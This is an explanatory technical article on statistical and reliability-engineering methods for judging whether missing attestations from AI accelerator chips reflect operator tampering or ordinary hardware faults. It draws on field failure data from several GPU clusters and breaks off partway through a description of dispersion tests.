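# Statistical tests for telling tampering from random hardware failure when AI chip attestations go missing

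## What an attestation gap is and what a test must decide

Attestation lets a computer chip prove its identity and the state of its firmware to a remote party. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip. The chip signs a report with a secret key, so the party that checks the report, called the verifier, can be confident that it came from a genuine chip with known firmware. The party that runs the chips is called the operator. Attestation is an old idea in computer security. It has become a subject in AI governance because governments that restrict exports of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, want to know what happens to those chips after they are sold.

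An attestation gap is a period in which expected attestations are missing, or a point at which a chip's record of its own history has restarted from nothing. Accelerators and the servers and networks around them break down, so most gaps presumably have innocent causes. But an operator who moves a chip across a border, or who wants to run something unobserved, also leaves a gap. Statistical tests can help assess whether a whole collection of gaps is consistent with faults alone. No published study appears to have applied such tests to real chip attestations. The methods come from reliability engineering and other fields that count rare events, and how well they fit attestation data is still disputed.

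### How a chip attests

Designs differ in detail but follow much the same sequence. In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key that never leaves the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can verify the chip's signatures, which can't be forged without the private key. Each time the chip starts up, it computes a hash of every piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite until the next restart.

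The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with its measurements and sends back the result. The verifier checks that the certificate traces back to the manufacturer and is still valid, that the signature matches, and that the reply contains the random number from the challenge. Without that number, an operator could record a good reply and replay it months later. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the manufacturer's list of fingerprints for firmware it has approved.

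A reply that fails one of these checks does not count as a gap. If a measurement matches nothing on the list, the verifier has signed evidence that the chip is running unapproved firmware and can investigate without a statistical test.

Attestation in this basic form does not show where a chip is, but a verifier can limit the possible locations by timing the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that comes back within ten milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent the challenge. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, call this ping-based location verification. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of those researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, they reviewed many methods and judged only this one and physical inspection to be verifiable,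 accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise says location checks are mainly useful for generating leads, by flagging chips that turn up outside their intended locations. A chip that has stopped answering provides no location to check, so the verifier needs a separate rule for it.

### Three forms of gap

A missed report is the smallest gap, in which one reply fails to arrive but the next one does. The cause could be a dropped network packet, a server reboot or a fault at the verifier's end. How much a missed report can hide depends on how often the verifier sends challenges. If it sends one every hour, a single miss leaves two hours between verified states. An operator who controls the server could use that time to load altered firmware, run a job and put the approved firmware back.

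In a lasting silence, a chip stops responding for weeks or permanently. This can happen because the chip has failed, or because its operator has removed it for repair, returned it under warranty or retired it. A chip shipped to a forbidden destination stops responding in the same way. The verifier can record when the silence began but has no end time, and on the first day it cannot tell a lasting silence from a missed report.

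With a reset record, the chip answers on time with a valid signature, but its counter or log has gone back to zero. Some designs keep a running count of restarts or a log of work done so that a verifier who checks once a month can see what happened in between. A reset erases that history, even though the chip may not have missed any attestations. A firmware update or a replacement circuit board can cause a reset, and so can an operator who wants to hide the record.

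Which of these matters most depends on the rule the verifier is trying to enforce. Under an export control, the main concern is lasting silence, because a chip that has left the country usually doesn't come back. Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI address a different risk, since states may keep their chips where they said they would and use them for training runs they promised not to carry out. The verifier then needs an account of what the chips did over the whole period, though not necessarily a live connection. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking compliance with rules on large training runs by having firmware on the chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, the numbers a model has learned, for an inspector to retrieve later. A week's network outage could do little harm to such a scheme, but a reset record might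 destroy the evidence it depends on.

### Where the data now come from

Until recently all this was hypothetical. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators, introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and announced its general availability on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server with accelerators. The agent streams readings to an NVIDIA cloud service and uses NVIDIA's attestation software for integrity checks. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it.

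The agent runs on the operator's own server, so an attestation can go missing while the chip still works, because the agent crashed or an administrator removed it. The service also covers health signals, such as memory errors and temperature, which could help explain a later gap. If a chip logs more and more memory errors for a week and then stops responding, it probably failed. But an operator willing to cut off the reports may also be willing to falsify earlier readings, so the verifier should give unsigned readings less weight than signed ones.

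Not every chip in the service supports attestation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), cryptographic attestation works on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, while the older Hopper chips supply only telemetry. When a Hopper chip stops reporting, the missing data is telemetry, which is weaker evidence than an attestation.

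Nvidia's monitoring service was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an opt-in tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. If operators can also leave at any time, a gap in a chip's reports may simply mean that its operator has left the service. The opt-in policy began to change in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud providers there now had to enrol to get official partner status, although participation otherwise remained voluntary.

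Then on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service already included over 100,000 data-centre chips. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

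Once reporting is compulsory, a gap is either a fault or a breach, and somebody has to decide which. How NVIDIA or the Bureau will decide is not public. TecnoAndroid found no start date for the requirement and no description of how the location checks will work in an audit. NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for operators who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

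### Two explanations and two errors

A verifier can check a report's signature only if the report arrives, so it cannot use cryptography to determine why a chip has stopped reporting. It sees the same gap whether someone unplugged a network cable or the cable worked loose.

An attestation gap can result from an ordinary fault or a deliberate act. "Tampering" here means a deliberate act meant to hide something, which excludes routine maintenance such as powering down a rack to replace a cooling pump. Operators can announce maintenance in advance so that the verifier can set those gaps aside, but an operator who learns that announced gaps escape scrutiny has a reason to announce more of them.

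A verifier usually cannot tell whether a single gap came from tampering or random hardware failure. Several hundred gaps provide more evidence, because tampering serves a purpose that may leave a pattern, such as too many gaps in one part of the building or gaps that begin whenever a large training run does. But a patient operator can scatter a handful of deliberate gaps at random among the ordinary ones, which leaves no pattern for a test to detect.

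A test can make two kinds of error. It gives a false alarm (a type I error) if the verifier concludes that there was tampering when faults caused all the gaps. It misses a case (a type II error) if there was tampering and the verifier fails to detect it. The power of the test is the chance of detecting tampering when it has occurred. With a given amount of data, the verifier can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

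The right balance between false alarms and missed tampering depends on the consequences of each. A false alarm that leads straight to sanctions is a serious injustice and, between states, possibly a diplomatic crisis, while one that leads to a visit wastes an inspector's time. CSET concluded from its cost-benefit analysis that the most effective system would probably combine ping-based checks with small numbers of physical inspections. Because inspections would be scarce in such a system, a natural use for a statistical test is to help decide which sites to inspect. Flagging a few sites a month might be tolerable, but flagging a few dozen would not be.

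### The table that every test needs

All the tests start from the same kind of table, with one row for each chip in each gap. The invented rows below assume hourly challenges. In them, a node is a server with several accelerators, a rack is a cabinet of nodes, and a pod is a group of racks that share network switches.

| Chip | Node | Rack | Pod | Start (last good report) | End (next good report) | Form of gap | Workload |
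|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417-3 | 417 | 209 | 21 | 3 March, 04:00 | 3 March, 06:00 | Missed report | Training run |
| 1288-6 | 1288 | 644 | 65 | 9 March, 17:00 | None by 31 March | Lasting silence | Idle |
| 52-1 | 52 | 26 | 3 | 14 March, 11:00 | 14 March, 12:00 | Reset record | Between jobs |

Some columns are more trustworthy than others. The chip's identity comes from its certificate, and the times come from the verifier's clock. In most arrangements, the chip's position in the building and the job it was running come from the records of the operator, who is the party under examination. An inspector can check a floor plan on a visit, but a log of past workloads is much harder to check.

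A verifier also knows the start of a gap only to within the time between two challenges. Chip 417-3 answered at 04:00 and missed the challenge at 05:00, so whatever happened to it happened during that hour. To test whether gaps begin when training jobs do, a verifier needs challenges spaced more closely than the timing difference it wants to detect.

The verifier needs more than a list of gaps, because forty gaps in a month is a lot for fifty nodes but very few for five thousand. It also needs a register of all monitored chips, including those that never missed a report, and a record of the workloads that ran without incident.

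### An invented cluster and a first null model

A test needs a null model, which describes the gaps that faults alone would produce. It compares the data with this model to judge whether there are too many gaps or whether they bunch together too much.

A hypothetical cluster has 2,000 nodes with eight chips each, or 16,000 chips. Each rack holds two nodes and each pod holds ten racks, so there are 1,000 racks and 100 pods. If gaps begin at a rate of 6.5 per 1,000 node-days, where a node-day is one node monitored for one day, the cluster has 13 gaps a day and 390 in 30 days, an average of 3.9 per pod.

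The figure of 6.5 comes from Meta's data on failed computing jobs in its own AI clusters. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of attestation gaps. The true rate could be higher, since an agent can crash without disturbing any job, or lower, since many jobs fail on nodes that keep attesting. At Meta's rate, the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence would have about 81 gaps a day, assuming they also sit eight to a node.

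These gaps are counted per node, not per chip. When a node goes down, its eight chips stop attesting together, so one event adds eight rows to the table. A verifier who counted each row as a separate gap would see the daily counts vary far more than independent faults would explain, and might suspect tampering when the cause was a failed power supply.

The simplest null model for such counts is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given average rate. It arises quite naturally here. On any one day each of the 2,000 nodes has a chance of 0.0065 of starting a gap. If the nodes fail independently and all have the same chance, the daily number of gaps follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 2,000 tosses of a very lopsided coin. Its mean is 13 and its variance is 13 × (1 − 0.0065), or about 12.9. When the individual chance is this small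 the binomial is almost the same as the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of exactly *k* events, where λ is the expected number, is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the daily number of gaps in the cluster has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6. Days with 9 or 17 gaps are therefore not unusual. Gaps occur on average just under two hours apart across the cluster and about 154 days apart on a single node.

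Chance alone also produces more repeat gaps than people tend to expect. A node averages 0.195 gaps over 30 days. By the formula, about 1,646 of the 2,000 nodes should have no gaps, about 321 should have one, and about 33 should have two or more, including about two nodes with three. A verifier who saw only those two nodes might well find them suspicious, though the null model predicts roughly that many.

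The p-value puts a number on this sort of surprise. It is the probability, if the null model is true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. The verifier has to settle beforehand what "extreme" means. Suppose it means a high number of gaps in a pod over 30 days, and that one pod has ten. With λ = 3.9, the probability of ten or more is 0.0069, or about one in 145. (This is not the probability that faults caused the gaps, still less one minus the probability of tampering.)

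If the verifier had chosen that pod before seeing any gap counts, 0.0069 would be fairly striking. But if the verifier looked at all 100 pods and picked the worst, ten gaps is hardly evidence of anything, because the chance that at least one pod out of 100 reaches ten by luck is about 50%.

When the verifier chooses a threshold, reducing one error increases the other. For example, an operator might add four deliberate gaps to the ordinary ones in a single pod, roughly doubling the expected number.

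| Raise an alarm if a pod has at least | False alarms per 30 days, over 100 pods without tampering | Chance of missing the pod with four deliberate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 gaps | 4.5 | 45% |
| 10 gaps | 0.7 | 80% |
| 12 gaps | 0.07 | 95% |

None of these thresholds works very well. With a threshold of eight, the verifier sends inspectors to four or five untampered pods every month and still misses tampering nearly half the time. With a threshold of twelve, it hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it also hardly ever detects tampering.

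How much a gap matters also depends on the rule being enforced. If an ordinary gap lasts two hours and stops attestations from all eight chips of a node, then 390 gaps leave 6,240 of about 11.5 million chip-hours unattested in a month. That is about 0.05%, too little to hide a large training run. An operator would need far longer gaps, or far more of them, to hide one. But a single gap could hide an export-control violation if the eight chips never come back.

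All the figures in the table assume that ordinary faults follow the Poisson model, which treats gaps as independent. Suppose a network switch fails and cuts off all twenty nodes of a pod at once. Under the Poisson model, the probability of twenty or more gaps in that pod in 30 days is below one in a hundred million. A test would reject the model because the gaps were not independent, even though no one had tampered with the chips. A usable null model has to allow for the ways accelerators and their surroundings actually fail.

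## How accelerators fail: models from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers study how often equipment fails, how its failure rate changes with age and how long repairs take. A verifier can use their models to estimate how many attestation gaps to expect from faults alone, and when. But the field data come from failed chips, failed computing jobs and error logs, so the verifier has to convert every published rate into a rate of attestation gaps before using it in a null model.

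### Hazard rates and lifetime models

The central quantity is the hazard rate *h*(*t*): the chance that a unit which has survived to age *t* fails in the next short interval, per unit of time. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that a unit fails by age *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the derivative of *F*(*t*), then

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

The cumulative hazard *H*(*t*) is the total hazard a unit faces between age zero and age *t*. The unit's probability of surviving to age *t* is e^(−*H*(*t*)).

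Three lifetime models cover most of the literature.

| Model | Probability of failure by age *t* | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−λ*t*) | λ at every age |
| Weibull | 1 − e^(−(*t*/η)^β) | (β/η)(*t*/η)^(β−1), which falls with age if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1 |
| Lognormal | Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ) | Starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls |

Under the exponential model, a three-year-old chip is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The constant-rate Poisson process rests on this assumption. The Weibull model has a shape parameter β and a scale parameter η, the age by which 63% of units have failed. In the lognormal model, the logarithm of the lifetime follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The symbol Φ denotes the standard normal distribution function.

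The shape parameter β has a large effect on the hazard of new hardware. With β = 0.7, the hazard is proportional to *t*^(−0.3), and since 10^(−0.3) is 0.50, it halves each time the age grows tenfold. A chip that has run for ten days has twice the hazard of one that has run for 100 days, and four times that of one that has run for 1,000. Manufacturing defects and bad installation can produce this pattern, because the weak units fail early and the sound ones remain.

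### Replacing chips and repairing nodes

A lifetime model describes a single failure. What happens afterwards depends on whether a technician replaces the failed unit or repairs it.

A replacement chip starts at age zero. If all the replacements come from the same population, the times between failures in one socket are independent draws from the same lifetime distribution, so the failures form a renewal process. With a shape parameter of 0.7, a chip's failure rate is highest when it is new, so each replacement raises the socket's failure rate again. The verifier can detect replacements because each new chip presents a different certificate.

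Repair usually leaves a node about as old as it was before. Rebooting a three-year-old server doesn't make it new. Engineers often describe such a node with a power-law process, in which the expected number of failures by age *t* is

*M*(*t*) = (*t*/θ)^β

and the failure rate at age *t* is (β/θ)(*t*/θ)^(β−1). The rate has the same form as the Weibull hazard, but here *t* is the age of the node, however many times it has failed already. When β is 1, both this process and the renewal process reduce to the ordinary Poisson process.

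On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, repairs far outnumber replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors on Delta's 448 A100 GPUs (an older generation of NVIDIA accelerator) over 895 days. The operators replaced four of those chips. A repair model is therefore the natural choice for missed reports, but a lifetime model fits better when a chip stops reporting for good.

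In the invented cluster of 2,000 nodes, a constant rate gave each pod an average of 3.9 gaps in 30 days. Suppose instead that a pod's expected number of gaps by day *t* is *t*^0.7. It would then average about 10.8 gaps in its first 30 days and 3.7 in the 30 days after its 300th. An alarm set at ten gaps would flag the new pod 64% of the time even without tampering. The verifier can avoid this mistake by including age in the null model, and it can date each chip from its first attestation instead of relying on the operator's records.

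*A Large-Scale Study of Failures in High-Performance Computing Systems* (Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson, 2006) analysed about 23,000 failures over nine years on more than 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.7 to 0.8 fitted the times between failures well. A shape below 1 means that the hazard falls with time since the last failure, so a machine is most likely to fail again soon after it has failed. This does not show that new machines fail more often than old ones. Average rates ranged from about 20 to 1,000 failures a year across the systems. The systems predate AI accelerators, so the study is more useful today for its methods than for its rates.

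### Survivors, competing causes and the Titan lifetimes

In any monitored fleet, most chips are still working at the time of analysis. The analyst knows only that each of them has lasted at least that long, so statisticians call their lifetimes censored. Leaving these chips out would make the hardware look far less reliable than it is.

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran from 2012 to 2019, provides the best public example for accelerators. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit memory errors and 1,127 "fell off the bus", which means the host computer lost its connection to the GPU. The other 15,099 lifetimes were censored. The paper's likelihood uses all the data. Each failed chip contributes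 *f*(*t*), the probability density of failing at age *t*, and each survivor contributes 1 − *F*(*t*), the probability of lasting at least to age *t*.

A chip that fails from one cause can no longer fail from the other, so the two are competing risks, and their hazards add:

*h*(*t*) = *h*_memory(*t*) + *h*_bus(*t*)

The verifier would receive no attestation in either case. Tampering adds a third term to the sum, and a test can detect it only if that term is large compared with the uncertainty in the other two.

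The hazard on Titan rose steeply with age. The fitted scale parameters correspond to a Weibull shape of about 5 for bus failures and about 7 for the main group of memory failures. At a shape of 5, doubling a chip's age multiplies its hazard by 16. Both kinds of failure typically occurred at around three and a half years. The cause was probably specific to the batch, since earlier work had traced both to failing resistors on the circuit boards. Min and colleagues left out the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards, few of which had failed, because they failed by different mechanisms. A verifier therefore has to estimate separately for each batch how the rate of gaps changes with age.

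The choice between the Weibull and lognormal models made little difference. The best Weibull model scored 26,273 on a measure of predictive error, where lower is better, and its lognormal counterpart scored 26,289. Both scores rose above 28,000 when the models left out each chip's position in the machine's layout and network. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis and allowed for either distribution.

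The censored likelihood also assumes that a chip's departure from the record carries no information about when it would have failed. This assumption matters more for attestation than it did for Titan. An operator who retires chips once they start to show errors violates it, because those chips were closer to failure than the ones that stayed.

### Rates from Meta, Delta and newer clusters

The invented cluster's rate of 6.5 gaps per 1,000 node-days comes from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on 11 months of records, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours, from two Meta clusters: RSC-1, with about 16,000 A100 GPUs, and RSC-2, with about 8,000.

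Their rate counts jobs using more than 128 GPUs that either ended because a node failed or failed around the time of a critical health-check alarm. Dividing this count by the node-days of runtime gave 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. Both figures are averages over months in which the rate varied widely.

The two clusters follow the same design, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 2.8. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads on RSC-1 may be responsible. Technicians also replaced GPUs there about three times as often as on RSC-2. The invented cluster would be expected to have 390 gaps a month at the higher rate and 140 at the lower. A verifier that assumed the lower rate when the higher one applied could have 250 unexplained gaps every month.

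Cui and colleagues counted errors in Delta's system logs, merging identical messages from the same GPU that came within five seconds. Besides the A100s, they followed 608 H100 GPUs, from the later Hopper generation, for 146 days and logged 1,821 errors. The study covers 11.7 million GPU-hours in total. A single node averaged 154 hours between errors for the A100s and 292 hours for the H100s.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) includes more recent data from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of them. Faults in high-bandwidth memory were the largest category at 22.9%. Host maintenance accounted for another 6.2%, and a verifier might be able to set those interruptions aside if the operator announced the maintenance beforehand.

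Converting everything to the same unit shows how much depends on the definition of a failure.

| System | Event | Events per 1,000 node-days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1, A100 | Failure of a large job | 6.50 | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Meta RSC-2, A100 | Failure of a large job | 2.34 | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Training job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of the job | 2.3 | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
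| Delta, A100 | Critical error in the log | 156 | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta, H100 | Critical error in the log | 82 | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta, H100 | Critical error, leaving out memory-management errors | 3.8 | Cui and colleagues |

Delta's rates are much higher than Meta's largely because they include errors in the memory management unit, which made up 1,737 of the 1,821 errors on the H100s. Faulty user code can trigger these errors. They often kill a job, but they don't necessarily stop the chip from responding. Without these errors, the H100 rate falls within the range of the job-failure rates.

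Age had a simpler effect on Delta than the Weibull examples would suggest. An error occurred somewhere in the A100 system every 0.15 hours on average during the testing period before it opened to users, and every 1.4 hours afterwards. Cui and colleagues estimated the cumulative hazard with the Nelson–Aalen method, which adds, at each failure, one divided by the number of units still at risk. The hazard fluctuated during normal operation but had no clear trend. A null model for a site like this could use one rate for the testing period and another afterwards.

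Error rates also carry over poorly from one chip generation to the next. Errors in an onboard control processor came every 590 hours per node on Delta's A100s, but every 177,536 hours on its H100s. Uncorrectable memory errors, however, came 3.2 times as often on each H100 as on each A100. Delta's H100s are part of a combined processor package called GH200, so ordinary H100 servers may behave differently. Rates also differ between sites that use the same generation. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compares 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers because each site's hardware settings and workloads can bias the results.

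No comparable field study of Blackwell chips appears to be public. Outsiders know least about the failure rates of Blackwell and its successor, the very chips that can attest in NVIDIA's monitoring service.

### Why pooled gaps look nearly Poisson

A cluster can produce nearly Poisson counts even if none of its nodes follows a Poisson process. A single node's failures may bunch together or be spaced fairly evenly. But when the verifier merges the gaps from 2,000 independent nodes, successive gaps nearly always come from different nodes, so any one node's past has little influence on when the next gap appears. This result, the Palm–Khintchine theorem, requires the nodes to be independent and each to contribute only a small share of the gaps.

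Pooling many parts also makes rare failures common. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if every link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still see its first job failure in less than half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives about 26 minutes.

Meta's data agree with this scaling. If failure rates add across nodes, a job's mean time to failure should be inversely proportional to its number of GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues found a mean of 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024, a ratio of 145. The predicted ratio is 128. The fit was good above 32 GPUs and less regular for small jobs, partly because experimental use caused groups of related failures.

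This supports the idea that rates add, but it supports the Poisson variance less strongly. Average times to failure could follow the same pattern even if the whole cluster's failure rate varied from month to month, which would spread the monthly counts more widely than a Poisson model allows. Pooling doesn't remove an age effect either. If all 2,000 nodes entered service in the same week, their combined gaps would form a Poisson process with a changing rate. Pooling also doesn't help within a single pod if most of the pod's gaps come from one lemon node, which fails repeatedly because of a lasting defect.

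### Checking a model by rescaling time

Once a verifier has a model in which the rate changes, it can no longer judge the intervals between gaps by their length in days. A week without gaps might be surprising for a new pod and perfectly normal for an old one. Time-rescaling solves this by measuring each interval in accumulated hazard. If gaps occur at ages *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the rescaled intervals are

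τ_*i* = *H*(*t*_*i*) − *H*(*t*_(*i*−1))

where *H* is the cumulative hazard under the model, or for a pod the expected number of gaps so far. If the model is right, these intervals are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The reason is the survival formula given earlier: the probability of getting through an accumulated hazard of *x* without an event is e^(−*x*), whatever path the hazard took on the way.

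For the pod with an expected *t*^0.7 gaps by day *t*, the interval from day 1 to day 2 has a rescaled length of 2^0.7 − 1, or 0.62, and the interval from day 300 to day 305 has a rescaled length of 0.63. Under this model, one day without gaps at the start is equivalent to about five days without gaps ten months later.

The verifier can then compare all the rescaled intervals with the exponential distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. With 390 rescaled intervals, about 37 should be shorter than 0.1 and about 19 longer than 3. Ninety intervals below 0.1 would mean that gaps come in bursts the model does not explain. A faulty switch or an operator disconnecting several nodes one after another could cause such bursts.

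Min and colleagues ran a closely related check on the Titan lifetimes. They converted each observed age into an accumulated hazard, −ln(1 − *F*(*t*)), and plotted the results against the distribution that a correct model would produce. Apart from three points, the plots followed the expected line well.

With hourly challenges, the verifier can't measure intervals between gaps that are shorter than an hour. Across the whole hypothetical cluster, 42% of intervals would be that short. Within a single pod the average interval is more than a week, so the check works better on each pod separately.

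Fitting the model to the same gaps it is supposed to test is a more serious weakness. An operator who disconnects a few nodes every week from the first day raises the fitted rate, so the rescaled intervals look ordinary. The verifier therefore needs a hazard estimated elsewhere, such as at a site that inspectors have already checked. However, Meta's two clusters show that a rate from another site can be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

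### How long an innocent gap should last

The same method works for gap lengths. Let *G*(*d*) be the probability that an innocent gap ends within time *d*. If the repair-time model is right, the values of −ln(1 − *G*(*d*)) for completed gaps should follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and an unusually high value indicates a gap that is too long for the model to explain easily. If a chip is still silent, its gap length is censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. In the example table, chip 1288-6 stopped responding on 9 March and had not returned by 31 March, so its gap had lasted at least 22 days.

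Repair times vary far more than an exponential model allows. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that failed A100 nodes took 0.88 hours on average to return to service, and failed H100 nodes took 2.2 hours. One H100 node was out of service for 19 hours after a memory error, and for two minutes after another memory error five days later. Schroeder and Gibson found that a lognormal distribution fitted repair times at Los Alamos well, with system averages ranging from less than an hour to more than a day.

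How suspicious a long gap looks depends on the distribution assumed for repair times. If repairs average 2.2 hours and follow an exponential distribution, the chance of one lasting more than 19 hours is about one in 5,600. With a lognormal distribution of the same mean and σ = 1.5 (an invented value), it is about one in 70. Under the lognormal distribution, a cluster with hundreds of gaps a month would have several this long every month without any tampering.

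*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, reports how long errors persisted in the logs, and the spread is even more extreme. For one type of memory error, the median was 75 seconds and the 95th percentile 341 seconds, but a few very long episodes pulled the mean up to 860 seconds. Nearly all errors of this type came from a single GPU, so a repair model fitted to them would mostly describe one bad chip.

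Given Delta's service times, a silence like the 22 days of chip 1288-6 is very unlikely, with a probability of about five in a million under the lognormal example. But Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, report much longer repairs from a large AI platform with 72,550 repair tickets over four years. Tickets confined to one layer, such as hardware or firmware, took 5.5 days on average to resolve. Those that involved hardware, firmware, management software and job scheduling together took 36.5 days. A ticket can stay open after a machine is running again, so these times probably overstate how long the chips were silent. Even so, a three-week silence would not be unusual at that operator. A verifier needs repair times from the operator's own site, or at least a similar one, before it can call a silence too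 long.

The verifier also needs a rate for chips that fail permanently. Replacements on Delta work out at about 0.4% of A100s and 0.8% of H100s a year. At those rates, roughly 60 to 130 of 16,000 chips would permanently stop attesting each year without any tampering. These estimates rest on only four A100 replacements and two H100 replacements, so the true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. On Titan, about 22% of the older batch failed during the machine's life. An operator could hide many diverted chips in a range that wide, unless the verifier insists on seeing the failed ones.

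### When failure and silence come apart

Failure models describe broken equipment, but a verifier sees only gaps in attestation, and many faults never cause one. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. In such cases the chip could keep attesting even though the job crashed, so job-failure rates may overstate the number of gaps.

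A failing chip can keep producing valid attestations, even when it is about to fail completely. Engineers call it a "gray failure" when a component still works but runs slowly. *MCCL* notes that these failures last 72 minutes on average when network congestion causes them, and sometimes much longer when the hardware is at fault. On Delta's H100s, built-in recovery mechanisms handled 92% of uncorrectable memory errors and left the GPU usable.

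However, the GPU has to reset to repair a memory error by replacing the faulty row with a spare one. At the H100 error rate on Delta, 16,000 chips would have about 130 uncorrectable memory errors a month. If an attestation design keeps its log in memory that a reset clears, many of these errors would leave a reset record that looks the same as a deliberate one.

Error logs often fail to explain gaps in attestation. When a GPU became unreachable over its connection to the server, the matching GPU error was missing from the logs 57% of the time on RSC-1 and 37% of the time on RSC-2. Some of Delta's nodes locked up before the driver could write anything. When an untampered chip disappears, it therefore often does so without warning, and a verifier shouldn't treat a clean log as a sign of tampering.

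Healthy chips can also stop sending attestations. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cautions that operators exclude nodes for a mix of reasons, including confirmed faults, slow performance and their own preventive judgement. An excluded node may have nothing wrong with it. If the operator powers it down, it leaves a gap in the attestations that no failure model has a term for.

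Network faults cause the most troublesome silences, because a single fault can cut off many working chips at once. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month and 0.051% of the switches suffer a critical error or crash. If the same rates held for the network that carries attestations, and each node in the invented cluster had one link, failed links would add about one gap a month to the 390 from other causes. If each pod had one switch, a switch failure would silence a whole pod somewhere in the cluster about once every 20 months.

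## Testing whether gaps are spread too unevenly

Even when every node is equally likely to fail, some pods get more gaps than others by chance. The Poisson model predicts how large these differences should be, and overdispersion is variance beyond that prediction. An operator who repeatedly disconnects the same few nodes creates overdispersion, and so does a loose cable, because both concentrate gaps on particular nodes. Overdispersion can be detected with a few lines of arithmetic, but finding its cause usually requires information beyond the counts.

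### The dispersion index and the score test

The dispersion index is the variance of a set of counts divided by their mean, so it should be about 1 under a constant-rate Poisson model. To find out how far above 1 it could get by luck, the verifier computes

*D* = Σ (*y*_*i* − *ȳ*)² / *ȳ*

where *y*_*i* is the number of gaps in pod *i* and *ȳ* is the average over all *n* pods. If every pod has the same rate, *D* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of *n* − 1 and a variance of 2(*n* − 1).

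Suppose the 100 pods of the invented cluster again average 3.9 gaps in 30 days, but with a variance of 7.8. The index is 2, and *D* is 99 × 2, or 198. Under the Poisson model, *D* would average 99 with a standard deviation of about 14, and it would exceed 123 only 5% of the time. Under that model, the probability that *D* is 198 or more is less than one in ten million.

This version of the test assumes that all pods have the same expected count. A score test drops that assumption. Dean and Lawless proposed one in 1989, which *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion* (2019) gives as

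*T* = Σ [(*y*_*i* − *m*_*i*)² − *y*_*i*] / √(2 Σ *m*_*i*²)

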